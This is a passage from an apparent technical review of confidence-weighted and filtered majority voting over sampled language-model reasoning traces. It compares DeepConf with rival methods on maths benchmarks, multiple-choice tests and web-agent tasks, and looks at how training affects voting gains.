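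*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes another rule, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency. The model generates samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. This reduced the number of samples by 80.1% on GSM8K and 78.5% on CommonsenseQA, but by only 33.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was about the same as with a vote over the full set of samples. Answers agree sooner on easy questions, as they did for DeepConf on AIME compared with HMMT.

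Both rules predate today's reasoning models, and their savings are measured against different numbers of samples, so the percentages don't show which method uses the least compute. A fair test would run plain voting with one of these rules and the same 512-trace limit, then measure how much more DeepConf saves.

### A favorable test with the same number of traces

In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepConf's filters with 512 traces on the same four contests, using four models. Plain voting averaged 69.2%. Weighting votes by average confidence raised this to 69.8%, and keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence raised it to 72.9%. The filter beat plain voting in nine of the 16 comparisons, matched it in six and did worse in one. Its average gain of 3.7 points, or about one problem per contest, is more than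 twice the average in Fu and colleagues' tests.

The choice of models and settings probably explains some of the difference. Wang and colleagues left out Qwen3 because its training controls entropy, which they say disrupts the confidence patterns they wanted to study. The largest loss in Fu and colleagues' table was for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025.

They also ran gpt-oss-20b without its high effort setting, and the filter raised its average accuracy from 82.5% to 85.0%. In Fu and colleagues' tests at high effort, plain voting averaged 92.3% on these contests, and the filter lowered that by about a point. When voting already solves nearly all the problems, the filter has few errors left to correct, and the model may make those errors consistently and confidently.

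Wang and colleagues propose a different score, Confidence Dynamic Gain, which rewards traces that become more confident. It adds to a trace's average confidence a multiple β of the difference between the last and first tenths of the trace:

s = average confidence + β × (confidence in last tenth − confidence in first tenth)

Suppose two traces have an average confidence of 14 and β is 10. If confidence rises from 13 to 15 in one trace, its score is 34. If it falls from 14 to 13.5 in the other, the score is 9. Scores this far apart can change a vote's outcome much more often than DeepConf's weights can. The method also multiplies an answer's average score by the square root of its number of votes, so quadrupling the votes only doubles this factor.

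This method averaged 74.6% without discarding any traces, 1.7 points more than DeepConf's tail filter. Removing the first tenth from the formula reduced the average to 70.2%, so the rise in confidence matters as well as its final level. The right value of β depends on the model, and the researchers estimated it using problems with known answers from a different contest than the one they were testing. DeepConf's filter has no such setting to fit.

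### Fewer traces and multiple-choice questions

The strict filter does worse when there are fewer traces to choose from. Liu and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. The model wrote 128 traces per question, and they held votes among those traces. The MMLU questions come from science and mathematics subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

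| Vote | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Top 10% by bottom-10% confidence | 92.0 | 92.7 | 73.3 |
| Top 90% by tail confidence | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |

The 90% filter changed the result by at most one question. The 10% filters lowered accuracy on every benchmark, and on MMLU they reduced the number of correct answers by 21 and 25 out of 300 questions.

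Liu and colleagues blame the smaller number of traces. Keeping 10% of 128 traces leaves only 13 to vote, compared with 51 in the original tests. Suppose each trace has a 60% chance of being right and all the wrong ones give the same answer. A majority vote is then right 99% of the time with 128 traces, 93% with 51 and 77% with 13. A filter that keeps 13 traces therefore has to pick much more accurate ones to match a vote over all 128.

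The number of voters may not explain all of the loss on MMLU. With 51 voters, Fu and colleagues' filter based on bottom-10% confidence also lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, another multiple-choice test, by 1 to 2 points on all three models they tested. Their tail filter raised accuracy on all three. These questions have only three wrong options, so a few confident but wrong traces can easily give the same answer and win the vote.

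Liu and colleagues used a small neural network to score each trace from its confidence values, taken in order. Weighting the votes by these scores improved on plain voting by 0.3 to 0.7 points, or one or two questions in 300.

With few samples, an ordinary setting such as temperature can matter more than confidence. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) tested DeepConf in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, where they propose a rival method. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small non-reasoning model, with two to eight samples per question. At eight samples, DeepConf raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 31.6% to 33.4%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 and using plain voting gave 41.3%. The model writes short answers, so the test provides little evidence of how well DeepConf finds weak stretches in long reasoning traces.

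### Web agents

A web agent has to choose an action at every step, and a wrong click can spoil all the steps that follow. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b propose several actions at each step and compared ways of choosing among them. With one proposal per step, the model completed 38.8% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. With ten, it completed 43.2% using plain voting and 43.8% using the best of three DeepConf variants, a difference of one task. The other two variants scored 42.4% and 40.6%.

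On a set of 300 tasks with more steps, voting among ten proposals per step lowered the agent's success rate. The agent succeeded on 22.6% of tasks with one proposal per step, 17.9% with plain voting among ten, and 18.3% to 20.0% with DeepConf among ten. DeepConf did best with three proposals, at 24.7%. On a set of short, easy tasks, DeepConf reached 90.3% with 20 proposals, compared with 87.8% for plain voting.

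A filter can do little in these tests, which use ten proposals rather than 512 traces. On about 42% of steps in WebArena-Lite, more than nine in ten proposals agreed, so reweighting them could hardly change the choice. Where the proposals disagreed, Lee and colleagues got better results by asking the model to compare them and pick one. With ten proposals, making this comparison only on disputed steps raised success on WebArena-Lite to between 44.2% and 47.9%, depending on how much disagreement was required to trigger it. This method needs no token probabilities, so it also works with models available only through a commercial service.

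### How training affects the vote

Filtering can correct a wrong majority vote only if some of the sampled answers differ from it. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, show that reinforcement learning can remove much of that disagreement. They trained four small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and took 160 samples per question. Training raised single-attempt accuracy in all four models, by 0.7 to 9.7 points, but lowered majority-vote accuracy in three of them, by up to 4.8 points. Errors in different samples had become more correlated, with the correlation in one model rising from 0.28 to 0.46.

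They then kept only the samples with the highest average log-probability and repeated the vote. This signal is closer to response probability than to DeepConf's token confidence. They chose how many samples to keep by testing on other questions from the same benchmark. Filtering raised the untrained models' accuracy by an average of 0.5 points and the fully trained models' by 0.01. In a third group, they split the training problems among several copies of each model and had the copies vote together. Filtering added 0.5 points there too, so training doesn't always remove the benefit.

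These models wrote at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and reasoning models may behave differently. In Fu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-8B, which learned from another model's traces, gained much more from filtering than the gpt-oss models did, as this explanation would predict. But Wang and colleagues found an average gain of 3.3 points for QwQ-32B, which had gone through reinforcement learning, so shared errors can't be the only factor.

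Developers may also be able to train models whose confidence is more useful in a vote. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that also rewards the model when its confidence separates right reasoning from wrong. The two models were almost equally accurate on single attempts, but weighting votes by confidence consistently helped the second model more.
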